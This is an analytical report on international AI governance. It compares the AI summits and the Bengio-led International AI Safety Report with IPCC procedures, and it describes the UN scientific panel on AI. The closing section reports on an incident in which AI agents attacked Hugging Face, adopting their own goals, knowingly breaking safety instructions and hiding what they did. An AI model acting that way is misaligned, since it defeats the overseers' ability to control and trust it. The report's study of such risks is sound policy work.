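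The sequence of themes fits this account, but a change of host can't fully explain why the agenda widened. Britain was still a co-host when it first widened in Seoul. The nuclear summits also moved from country to country, but they kept to their subject, apart from adding radioactive sources and some questions about reactor safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

| Feature | Nuclear Security Summits | AI summits |
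|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Four in six years | Four in 27 months |
| Countries | 47, then 53, 53 and 52 | 28 at Bletchley; more than 90 expected in Paris |
| Main subject | Nuclear terrorism throughout | Safety of frontier AI, then AI in general |
| Specific promises | By governments, alone or in groups | At Seoul, by companies |
| Follow-up | Progress reports by governments | Company frameworks, due by the Paris summit |
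| Ending | Planned; five action plans | None planned; hosts announced through 2028 |

Unlike the AI summits, the nuclear summits had an almost fixed guest list and an American president who cared about them throughout. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. Vance's speech suggests that the new administration might well have refused a narrower text on safety too. Britain's refusal is better evidence for the critics, since one of its objections was that the French text neglected security.

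Defenders of a broader series can argue that AI risks cross borders and that a small club of rich countries has no right to set the rules for everyone. Wider summits did bring in more governments, but most of them joined when safety was already a minor theme, so their signatures show little about whether they would accept limits on frontier AI. Many countries also remained outside the summits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. That figure may be imprecise, because it would leave only about 80 of the UN's 193 members with earlier experience, fewer than France expected at the Paris summit.

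The Global Dialogue has also weakened the case for making the summits broad. It convened all 193 UN members in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and an invitation-only summit can't be more inclusive than that. The summits could still bring together the few countries and companies that build the most capable models.

Velasco and colleagues therefore propose splitting the series in two. A core group of about 16 members, including the United States, China and the European Union, would deal with frontier AI, possibly with the leading companies as observers. A wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. The past, present and future hosts would plan together, supported by a small permanent staff. Some of the memo's contributors helped to organise Bletchley or work for Google DeepMind, so they are likely to favour returning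 to the original format. The proposal would let more countries attend without making safety compete with every other subject. But it would not give the United States a reason to sign anything, and governments had not adopted it by July 2026.

### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, outside the existing series. Its subject was narrow, and its host country builds no frontier models. Advance estimates ranged from about 150 participants to more than 250, some of them online. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were due to attend. The organisers planned no treaty or negotiated text and excluded military uses of AI.

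Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He made a milder request when he spoke to reporters at the close. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the hosts were calling on governments to "begin discussions".

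The global AI safety framework urged by UN Secretary-General António Guterres would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents, but did not want a single model for everyone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country build its own system for assessing and managing risks. Those systems are unequal. Rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Gill's figures, cited by Mediafax.

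Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted firmer powers. She thought that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that governments should be able to switch off a model they had bought. Guterres has also proposed a fund to help countries develop AI skills, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the hosts' closing declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

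Some governments had already begun to act in smaller groups. Thirty-two countries and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. President Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of selling in participating markets. As with gift baskets, governments could sign either text without waiting for everyone else, but both texts are weaker if the countries that matter most stay out. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for almost all of the year he allowed.

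## The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's procedures

The hosts of the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on AI risks from Yoshua Bengio, and it has become the summits' most regular product. His group published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in late 2025. Each is a scientific assessment, a structured review of existing research that informs governments without making policy. The best-known scientific assessments are the IPCC's reports on climate change, and people were already calling for an "IPCC for AI" before the Bletchley summit began.

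### The proposal of October 2023

Two weeks before the summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. In their Financial Times article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), they argued that politicians did not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. The panel would regularly inform them about the capabilities and risks of AI systems and where the technology might be in three years.

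Eight days later, five more people signed a fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the outline.

Suleyman and Schmidt admired the IPCC because it gathers and summarises climate science but does no research of its own. They thought an AI panel that also stayed out of policy would be cheap to run and free of conflicts of interest. They wanted computer scientists to staff and lead it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats".

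This is an odd description of the IPCC, whose members are governments. Scientists write its reports, but the member governments meet in plenary to make all the major decisions about its organisation and work, according to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to copy the IPCC's scientific work but not its decision-making by governments.

In other respects, Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to do more than the IPCC does. They hoped companies would trust it enough to share detailed information, and that it would help develop measures of AI progress where none existed. Developing such measures comes close to the primary research that Suleyman and Schmidt were glad the IPCC avoids.

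At the end of the summit, Rishi Sunak announced that like-minded governments had agreed on an international advisory panel modelled on the IPCC, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The institute, an American free-market think tank, opposed the idea. The British government set up something smaller than Suleyman had proposed, commissioning one report under one chair with an initial mandate of about a year. Governments had an advisory panel, but its only role was to comment on drafts.

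The article may have influenced Sunak, but the timing alone can't establish that. There is better evidence that British officials had the IPCC in mind by the following February, when they published the report's guiding principles and described them as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". This statement of intent dates from the right time, so it meets the standard that the EMBL case suggests. Determining whether the drafters also copied the IPCC's procedures requires comparing the two sets of rules.

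### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The IPCC (2018) publishes detailed procedures, which its member governments adopted in 1999 and have amended several times. A major assessment normally goes through these steps:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The member governments then decide whether to prepare the report at all, and agree on its scope, timetable and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected officers of the relevant working group choose from these lists and may add other experts known for their publications. They aim for a range of views, and each team should include at least one author from a developing country.
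3. The authors write a first draft from the published literature. Outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft, again for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single set of comments.
5. Two to four review editors for each chapter advise the authors on revisions. They cannot have written or reviewed the material they edit.
6. The authors use standard terms to express how certain each finding is.
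7. Government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They consult the lead authors to make sure it still agrees with the chapters.
8. The delegates accept the full report, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed every line.

The choice of standard term depends on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Some terms also stand for probabilities. In the IPCC's guidance, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent, so the terms mean the same thing in every chapter.

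The last two steps give governments more influence over the chapters than the word "acceptance" suggests. Once delegates have accepted a report, its authors may change the chapters only to correct grammar, make minor edits, or bring them into line with the summary (or, in some reports, an overview chapter). They must list any changes of this last kind in writing. The authors may therefore revise a science chapter to match a sentence that diplomats negotiated. Outsiders can follow much of this because the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

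The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how the IPCC might use AI. The cycle involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, and produced about 8,000 pages.

### How Bengio's group writes the AI report

The rules for the AI report are much shorter and give most decisions to the chair. The UK government published them on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*.

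Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. Governments neither meet to agree on an outline nor nominate writers. The secretariat advises Bengio on which writers to choose, and he also appoints a group of senior advisers. The 2026 edition had a writing team of over 30, led by Bengio with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

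Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Under the 2024 rules, the countries present at Bletchley, the European Union and the United Nations could each nominate one member. The OECD later gained a seat. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice during the preparation of each report and comments on drafts.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts of the parts of the second edition they knew about. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then read a consolidated draft. The 18 companies on the list of reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. No review editors oversaw how the writers handled comments, and the 2024 rules do not require anyone to publish the comments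 or the replies.

The rules also do not define a scale of terms for expressing uncertainty. The writers must make clear where experts agree, and explain where they disagree and why.

When panel members disagree about a draft, Bengio and the secretariat first try to find a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides. The members then see a nearly final version, and anyone who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Even a majority of the governments' nominees cannot change a sentence without the chair's consent.

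The secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, where nine of the secretariat members listed for the 2026 edition worked. Another five worked at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec where Bengio is scientific adviser. The secretariat recruits the writers, organises the panel's meetings, coordinates edits and advises Bengio on making the report suitable for policymakers. The British state owns the report's copyright.

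Accounts differ on who agreed to these rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the British government had set the procedures unilaterally. The UK government (2025) said in January 2025 that the chair and the advisory panel had agreed to them. These accounts could both be accurate if the panel endorsed rules that officials had already written. Either way, governments did not negotiate the rules the way the IPCC's members negotiate theirs.

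### What the drafters took from the IPCC

The IPCC is a United Nations body under the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Its money goes through the two organisations' joint trust fund, as set out in its financial rules (IPCC, 1996). The International AI Safety Report has no comparable legal or financial foundation.

| Feature | IPCC assessment | International AI Safety Report |
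|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Intergovernmental UN body | Commission from the British government as summit host |
| Funding | Joint trust fund of two UN organisations | Britain provides the secretariat; the rules create no shared fund |
| Length of cycle | Typically five to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts, adaptation and ways to limit climate change | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks |
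| Outline | Governments agree | Chair decides |
| Authors | Governments and observers nominate; elected officers select | Chair appoints |
| Review | Two rounds, with review editors; comments published | Specialists, then the panel, advisers, companies and civil society |
| Uncertainty | Standard terms | Writers explain agreement and disagreement |
| Final text | Governments approve the summary and accept the chapters | Chair decides |
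| Dissent | Governments' substantial disagreements noted | Footnote or appendix for panel members |
| Evidence without peer review | Selected sources, under special rules | Allowed if of high quality |
| Company evidence | No separate category in the main procedures | Published company material; no channel for confidential data |

The government's February 2024 announcement listed comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment as the report's principles. The IPCC's principles are comprehensiveness, objectivity, openness and transparency. The two lists are very similar, but almost any scientific body would claim these principles.

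The IPCC's procedures refer repeatedly to "scientific, technical and socio-economic" views and information, and the British rules ask writers to consider "relevant scientific, technical, and socio-economic evidence". This less common phrase is better evidence of borrowing, because few people writing rules for a report on AI would choose those three terms independently. The phrase and the government's own statement together make it very likely that the drafters consulted the IPCC's text. Both sets of rules also require neutrality on policy.

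The International AI Safety Report takes its function and some of its principles from the IPCC, but none of the rules that give governments control of an IPCC assessment. It relies on the judgement of a chair instead of the IPCC's procedure.

The AI report is closer to a less familiar type of IPCC document, the Technical Paper. A small team of authors drafts a Technical Paper, and experts and governments review the draft together for at least four weeks. Governments then have at least four more weeks for a final review, after which the authors finish the text in consultation with the IPCC's elected officers. Governments do not meet to approve it. The paper can record a government's unresolved objections in a footnote, much as the AI report does.

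Nothing suggests that British officials had Technical Papers in mind, and a footnote is an obvious place to record a dissent. Still, Technical Papers show that the IPCC can also work without line-by-line approval. It does so only to repackage material from assessments that governments have already accepted, and Bengio's group had no such assessment to draw on.

The different treatment of evidence matters more for AI than it would for the climate, because much of the important research on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals and companies hold much of the data. The IPCC can also use work that has not been peer-reviewed, but its authors must justify including unpublished material and make it available to reviewers. The AI report's writers have more freedom to choose among published sources, and they depend heavily on what companies decide to publish.

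In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The wording is careful, since the tests did not show that the models would provide such help. The evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in how people see their products, and some large developers also reviewed the draft. To address this, the rules require transparency about sources and contributors' interests. They do not give the writers a right to see companies' unpublished results, so the process does not include the confidential reporting that Suleyman's group hoped for.

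### Ireland's objections

The interim report, published in May 2024, included a short dissent from Ireland's representative on the panel, who disagreed with its coverage and was concerned that its general tone was "excessively negative". Bengio's rules allowed the report to come out on time with the objection included, whereas under the IPCC's rules an Irish delegate could have held up the summary until other governments accepted different wording.

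The Irish representative was right, at least about the report's focus. Pouget and colleagues observed that the report dealt only with risks, while many countries cared at least as much about the benefits of AI. But Britain's mandate to Bengio had set that focus, so he could not have fully answered the objection by changing adjectives.

Ireland had more success on human rights. Ciarán Seoighe, a member of the advisory panel, said that experts in Ireland had objected to the treatment of fundamental human rights in earlier drafts. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, he said the team in Britain had dealt with this in later versions. The change required no vote or negotiation with other governments, but it did depend on the writers being willing to listen. Susan Leavy, an Irish specialist in AI ethics, also joined the core writing group.

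The first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as the dangers of the most advanced systems. By then Bengio's group worried that a yearly report would be out of date for much of the year. In October 2025 they published the first "key update" because the field was, in their words, "advancing far too fast for a single annual report" (quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. An update on those subjects had no obvious place for the Irish complaint about tone or the wider question of coverage.

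The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, changed the coverage again. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, the team narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those from the most capable systems. They dropped the earlier discussions of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new UN scientific panel would look at AI more broadly. They kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, and added a paragraph on AI's benefits to the executive summary. Leavy was now one of the senior advisers.

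The January 2025 edition gave more space to harms affecting individuals, but some of that space was gone a year later. There may have been good reasons for this, since covering fewer subjects lets the writers examine each one more closely. The chair could make the change after consulting people whose comments he did not have to publish, whereas a change of this size in an IPCC assessment would have needed the governments' agreement at the outline stage.

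The case for speed is easier to see in the findings on AI agents. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year earlier the figure had been under ten minutes. It had therefore at least tripled, and if it went on tripling every year for the length of a short IPCC cycle, the growth would be:

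- 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times in five years

Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate, but a report that took five years to write would have been of little use to a government trying to follow that progress.

Even the short cycle leaves room for confusion. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release for the same edition, says AI can complete some software tasks that take a person "multiple hours". That figure and the half-hour figure can both be right, because an agent that usually succeeds at half-hour tasks may sometimes succeed at much longer ones. A fixed vocabulary like the IPCC's might have made it clearer what success rate "reliably" means.

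### Who backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The press release's count of "more than 30 countries and international organisations" is correct only if it includes the three organisations.

The 29 countries included China, India, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States was not among them, though it had been one of the 30 countries behind the previous edition, which named its Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version. The department did not explain why. The officials may have disliked the content or been following a wider policy, since the United States also left the Paris climate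 agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

Backing the report means less than backing an IPCC report. Nominating an expert does not commit a government to any of the findings, and a disclaimer at the front states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China's presence on the list is therefore no evidence that Beijing accepts what the report says about losing control of AI. Britain and India went a little further, with a minister from each writing a foreword. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw used his to support safety testing and call for fair access to data and computing power.

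Taking part commits governments to little, which may also explain why so many have stayed. A government can let a scientist comment on a sentence about its own companies even if it would refuse to approve that sentence. Chinese officials did not sign the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit, but China still had a nominee on the panel in 2026.

### What the report gains and loses without government approval

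Defenders of the report's design say it makes the work faster. The British government published the rules on 1 February 2024, and Bengio's group published the interim version on 17 May, 15 weeks later. The IPCC's two main reviews alone normally take at least 16 weeks in total.

However, line-by-line approval takes up only a small part of the time needed for an IPCC assessment. Most of the time goes to assessing tens of thousands of papers, writing, and reviewing the drafts. For a Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of several IPCC reports, governments receive the final draft eight weeks before they meet. They then need five to seven working days to approve a summary of five to ten pages line by line and go through the longer text section by section. The 2026 AI report was 220 pages long, with an executive summary of about three pages. Approving that summary would take perhaps two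 or three months, if governments could agree on it, so approval could in principle fit within a yearly cycle.

That last condition makes independence the better argument. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. They think the risk of dilution is greatest when scientists have to judge how likely future outcomes are. Much of the AI report consists of such judgements, and Bengio's team added more scenarios and forecasts to the 2026 edition. Governments that want to protect their own AI industry or restrict a rival's would have strong reasons to dispute the wording.

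Pouget and colleagues report the accusation against the IPCC but do not show that government approval was the cause. IPCC authors also have some protection, because delegates are supposed to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, and the lead authors advise them. The AI report is not entirely free of government influence either, since a British government institute runs its secretariat and has a say in who writes it and how it reads. Britain may never have abused that position, but readers would find abuse harder to detect than at the IPCC, where they can compare the drafts and comments.

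Approving an IPCC summary takes effort, but it makes governments partly responsible for the text. Buck and colleagues write that authors and governments agree in the approval sessions on an official view of climate change, which negotiators at the UN climate talks usually do not question. A delegate who has accepted a sentence about sea levels cannot easily dismiss it a year later as one scientist's opinion. Pouget and colleagues add that the process itself is valuable because officials get to know one another and the science. The AI report has no such government approval, so a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that no government agreed to it.

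The American decision in 2026 is good evidence for the existing design. If the summary had needed unanimous approval, Washington could have delayed it or insisted on weaker wording. Instead, the United States could withhold only its own support, and the report appeared two weeks before the New Delhi summit, as planned. Approving the text would have given the United States a stake in the findings, which might have made it harder to walk away, but a new administration would not have had to respect that stake. The United States left the Paris agreement even though American governments had taken part in approving the IPCC's summaries for decades.

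Government ownership also matters less while governments have nothing to negotiate. The IPCC's summaries matter to diplomats, who use them in talks under a climate treaty. Governments had no comparable talks on frontier AI in 2026, so a painfully negotiated summary would have had few immediate uses. If they take up Guterres's request for a common framework, they may need an agreed account of the risks, and the lack of government approval could then become a weakness. For now the arrangement looks like the better choice, although it relies heavily on trust in one chair.

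There are also options between a chair's sole authority and unanimous approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council should be able to amend an AI assessment if two-thirds of its members supported the change. The council would approve the final text by consensus where possible and otherwise by the same majority. On a body the size of Bengio's advisory panel, with 32 members, the numbers would be:

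- votes needed to amend a sentence: two-thirds of 32 = 21.3, so 22
- members who could block an amendment: 11

No single government could then force or prevent a change, though a large bloc could. The Oxford group designed this rule for the United Nations, but it would also suit a report with fewer members.

Pouget and colleagues preferred to separate the tasks. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years, while independent scientists continued to assess advanced AI every year. Two of the paper's contributors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later wrote for the 2026 edition, so they were not entirely detached from the scientists' report. But the group recognised that one report is unlikely to be both quick and politically binding.

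Pouget and colleagues considered three possible permanent hosts for the yearly report. The network of AI safety institutes was the natural successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work but was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. In January 2025 the British government agreed to provide the secretariat until governments found a suitable long-term host. It was still doing so when the second edition came out a year later.

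By July 2026 Bengio was also co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the two efforts share some experts so that the UN could draw on the other group's technical knowledge, but warned that too close a connection could slow or compromise the independent report.

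## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs is governments' second attempt to set up an IPCC for AI. France and Canada made the first in 2018, but within two years it had become a different kind of body.

### The French and Canadian panel

President Macron proposed an international panel in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy. Prime Minister Trudeau joined him in a statement that June, and in December the two governments announced a mandate for the panel. United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* described the plan as modelled on the IPCC and compared AI to the climate in its complexity and uncertainty.

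The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published for the International Panel on AI was already looser than the IPCC's. The panel would write "reports and assessments, at the request of its members" and try to cover the whole field, but it would also share good practice, convene other projects, and include companies and campaign groups alongside scientists and governments.

France and Canada then had to find members. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the French digital minister, Cédric O, said his country was working to bring in others, "especially within the G7". The United States resisted longest of the G7 members because its officials worried the panel would hamper AI development. At the Biarritz summit in August 2019, the G7 leaders acknowledged a Global Partnership on AI instead.

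The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States and the EU. According to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, its experts were to carry out research and pilot projects. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* reports that centres in Paris and Montréal supported the working groups and the OECD hosted the secretariat. In 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI.

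The plan lost its comprehensive assessment, the part that most resembled the IPCC, but kept government control. A council of ministers took all the major decisions, including those on membership, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. The order of events suggests that France and Canada gave up the assessment to win members, since a government has less to fear from a pilot project than from an assessment of its industry. No published record confirms that they made this trade deliberately.

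### Resolution 79/325

The UN's High-level Advisory Body revived the idea in September 2024. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reports that the body asked for a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC. In that month's Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, governments promised to create a panel. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the panel's design.

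The first draft, in March 2025, placed an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly above a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the source of this description, recommends giving the 40 upper seats to governments. Instead, by 24 June the negotiators' draft had a single panel of 40 people serving in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2025).

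The Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets these main terms:

- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
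- They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year from existing research, and thematic briefs whenever they see a need.
- The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year.
- The panel does not deal with military AI.

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and others discuss cooperation there, and the panel presents its report.

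The panel clearly took its function from the IPCC, since the advisory body stated that intention and the tasks match. The wording of the mandate also points to the IPCC, which has long described its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The rule on co-chairs resembles IPCC practice too, but it may simply be common UN practice, since the same resolution applies it to the chairs of the Dialogue.

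### What the negotiators left open

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. His bloc wanted a larger role in nominating experts and what he calls a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles either, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set.

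Oweke negotiated for one side, and the other side may remember the talks differently. But the resolution supports his account on the main point, because it contains no rules for reviewing drafts, settling disagreements or approving a report.

The negotiators could have followed the model of IPBES, the biodiversity panel founded in 2012. It reviews research on nature and its benefits to people. Every member state has a seat in its plenary, which sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how experts prepare reports and who approves them. The table compares IPBES with the two AI assessments.

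| Question | IPBES | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | Plenary of member states | British government, as summit host | Not settled in the resolution |
| Who settles the final text? | Experts write it; governments approve the summary | The chair | The 40 members |
| How long does a report take? | About three years | About a year | A year |

A plenary that approved every summary would probably have been too slow for a yearly report on AI. But governments could have set the rules once and left the text of each report to the scientists, which would have met much of the developing countries' request without letting diplomats edit findings. The richer countries still had some reason to refuse, because a plenary that writes the rules can also rewrite them after a report it dislikes.

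Governments also tried to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke says that UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and that member states wanted the secretariat to draw on many agencies rather than be entrusted to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, still coordinates the secretariat, but its staff also come from other agencies. The panel's *FAQ* says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

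Governments still have some collective power over the panel because they can reconsider its terms in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact. The panel also depends on donations, because the resolution provided support only "within existing resources". Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for or supported its first report.

### The vote on members

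More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. When Guterres's list of 40 reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result:

- in favour: 117
- against: 2 (Paraguay and the United States)
- abstaining: 2 (Tunisia and Ukraine)
- remaining UN members: 193 − 121 = 72

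The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. She said her government would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the selection as "nontransparent", according to the Inquirer.

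The panel cannot regulate anything, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy, so the first complaint does not apply to it. The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss. Guterres named the three UN bodies that had reviewed the candidates, and the UN published general criteria, but neither explains why these 40 people were chosen over the other applicants. The US objection to the panel's existence also came late, since the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

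Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Governments had not set rules for how the panel would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. Britain, which voted in favour, asked the members to agree on these procedures among themselves and publish them.

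### The preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They launched a preliminary report on 1 July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), they wrote it over one three-day in-person meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. Editors from the United Nations University helped draft it and answered to the panel on content.

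The members wrote that the report represented a "broad consensus" and that nobody had to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that each finding had needed broad scientific agreement to be included, according to The National. The members described no round of outside review and promised wider consultation later. The IPCC's two main reviews alone would have taken nearly all of the 17 weeks between the first meeting and the launch.

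The report covers many more subjects than Bengio's other report, including farming, schools and child safety. Its central warning is that AI's abilities are improving faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. The panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes do not follow them.

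A report confined to the most advanced systems would probably have omitted some of the findings. For example, translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The members also listed questions they could not answer, such as whether AI's help with individual tasks will raise productivity across economies.

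A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating it. She and her colleagues made several complaints:

- The panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their gifts, and did not publish members' interests.
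- It did not explain how it had chosen its priorities or what counted as consensus.
- It was supposed to record scientific disagreements, but smoothed them over.
- It warned that developers often test their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

They also found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they can with the IPCC's summaries. The panel has a good answer to this, because the resolution gives governments no power to approve a report, and the members wrote that they had full discretion over its content. The complaint about disagreement is stronger, because a minister can learn from a list of open questions where evidence is missing, but not where the 40 experts disagreed about the same evidence.

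### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments had five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue, chaired by the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, opened in Geneva on 6 July. Before the meeting, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

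The resolution asked the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting only for a summary, not an agreement. The second Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027, is more ambitious because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The panel's next annual report will be ready for that meeting, so governments may be negotiating while they read it.

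### The brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

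The members offered two explanations for the incident. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about it was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable. They also looked at safeguards in aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

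The panel's brief came out less than a month after METR's findings on the attack. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports figures from the brief that match METR's, including the more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. This suggests that the panel analysed other people's investigations, as its mandate requires, rather than conducting its own.

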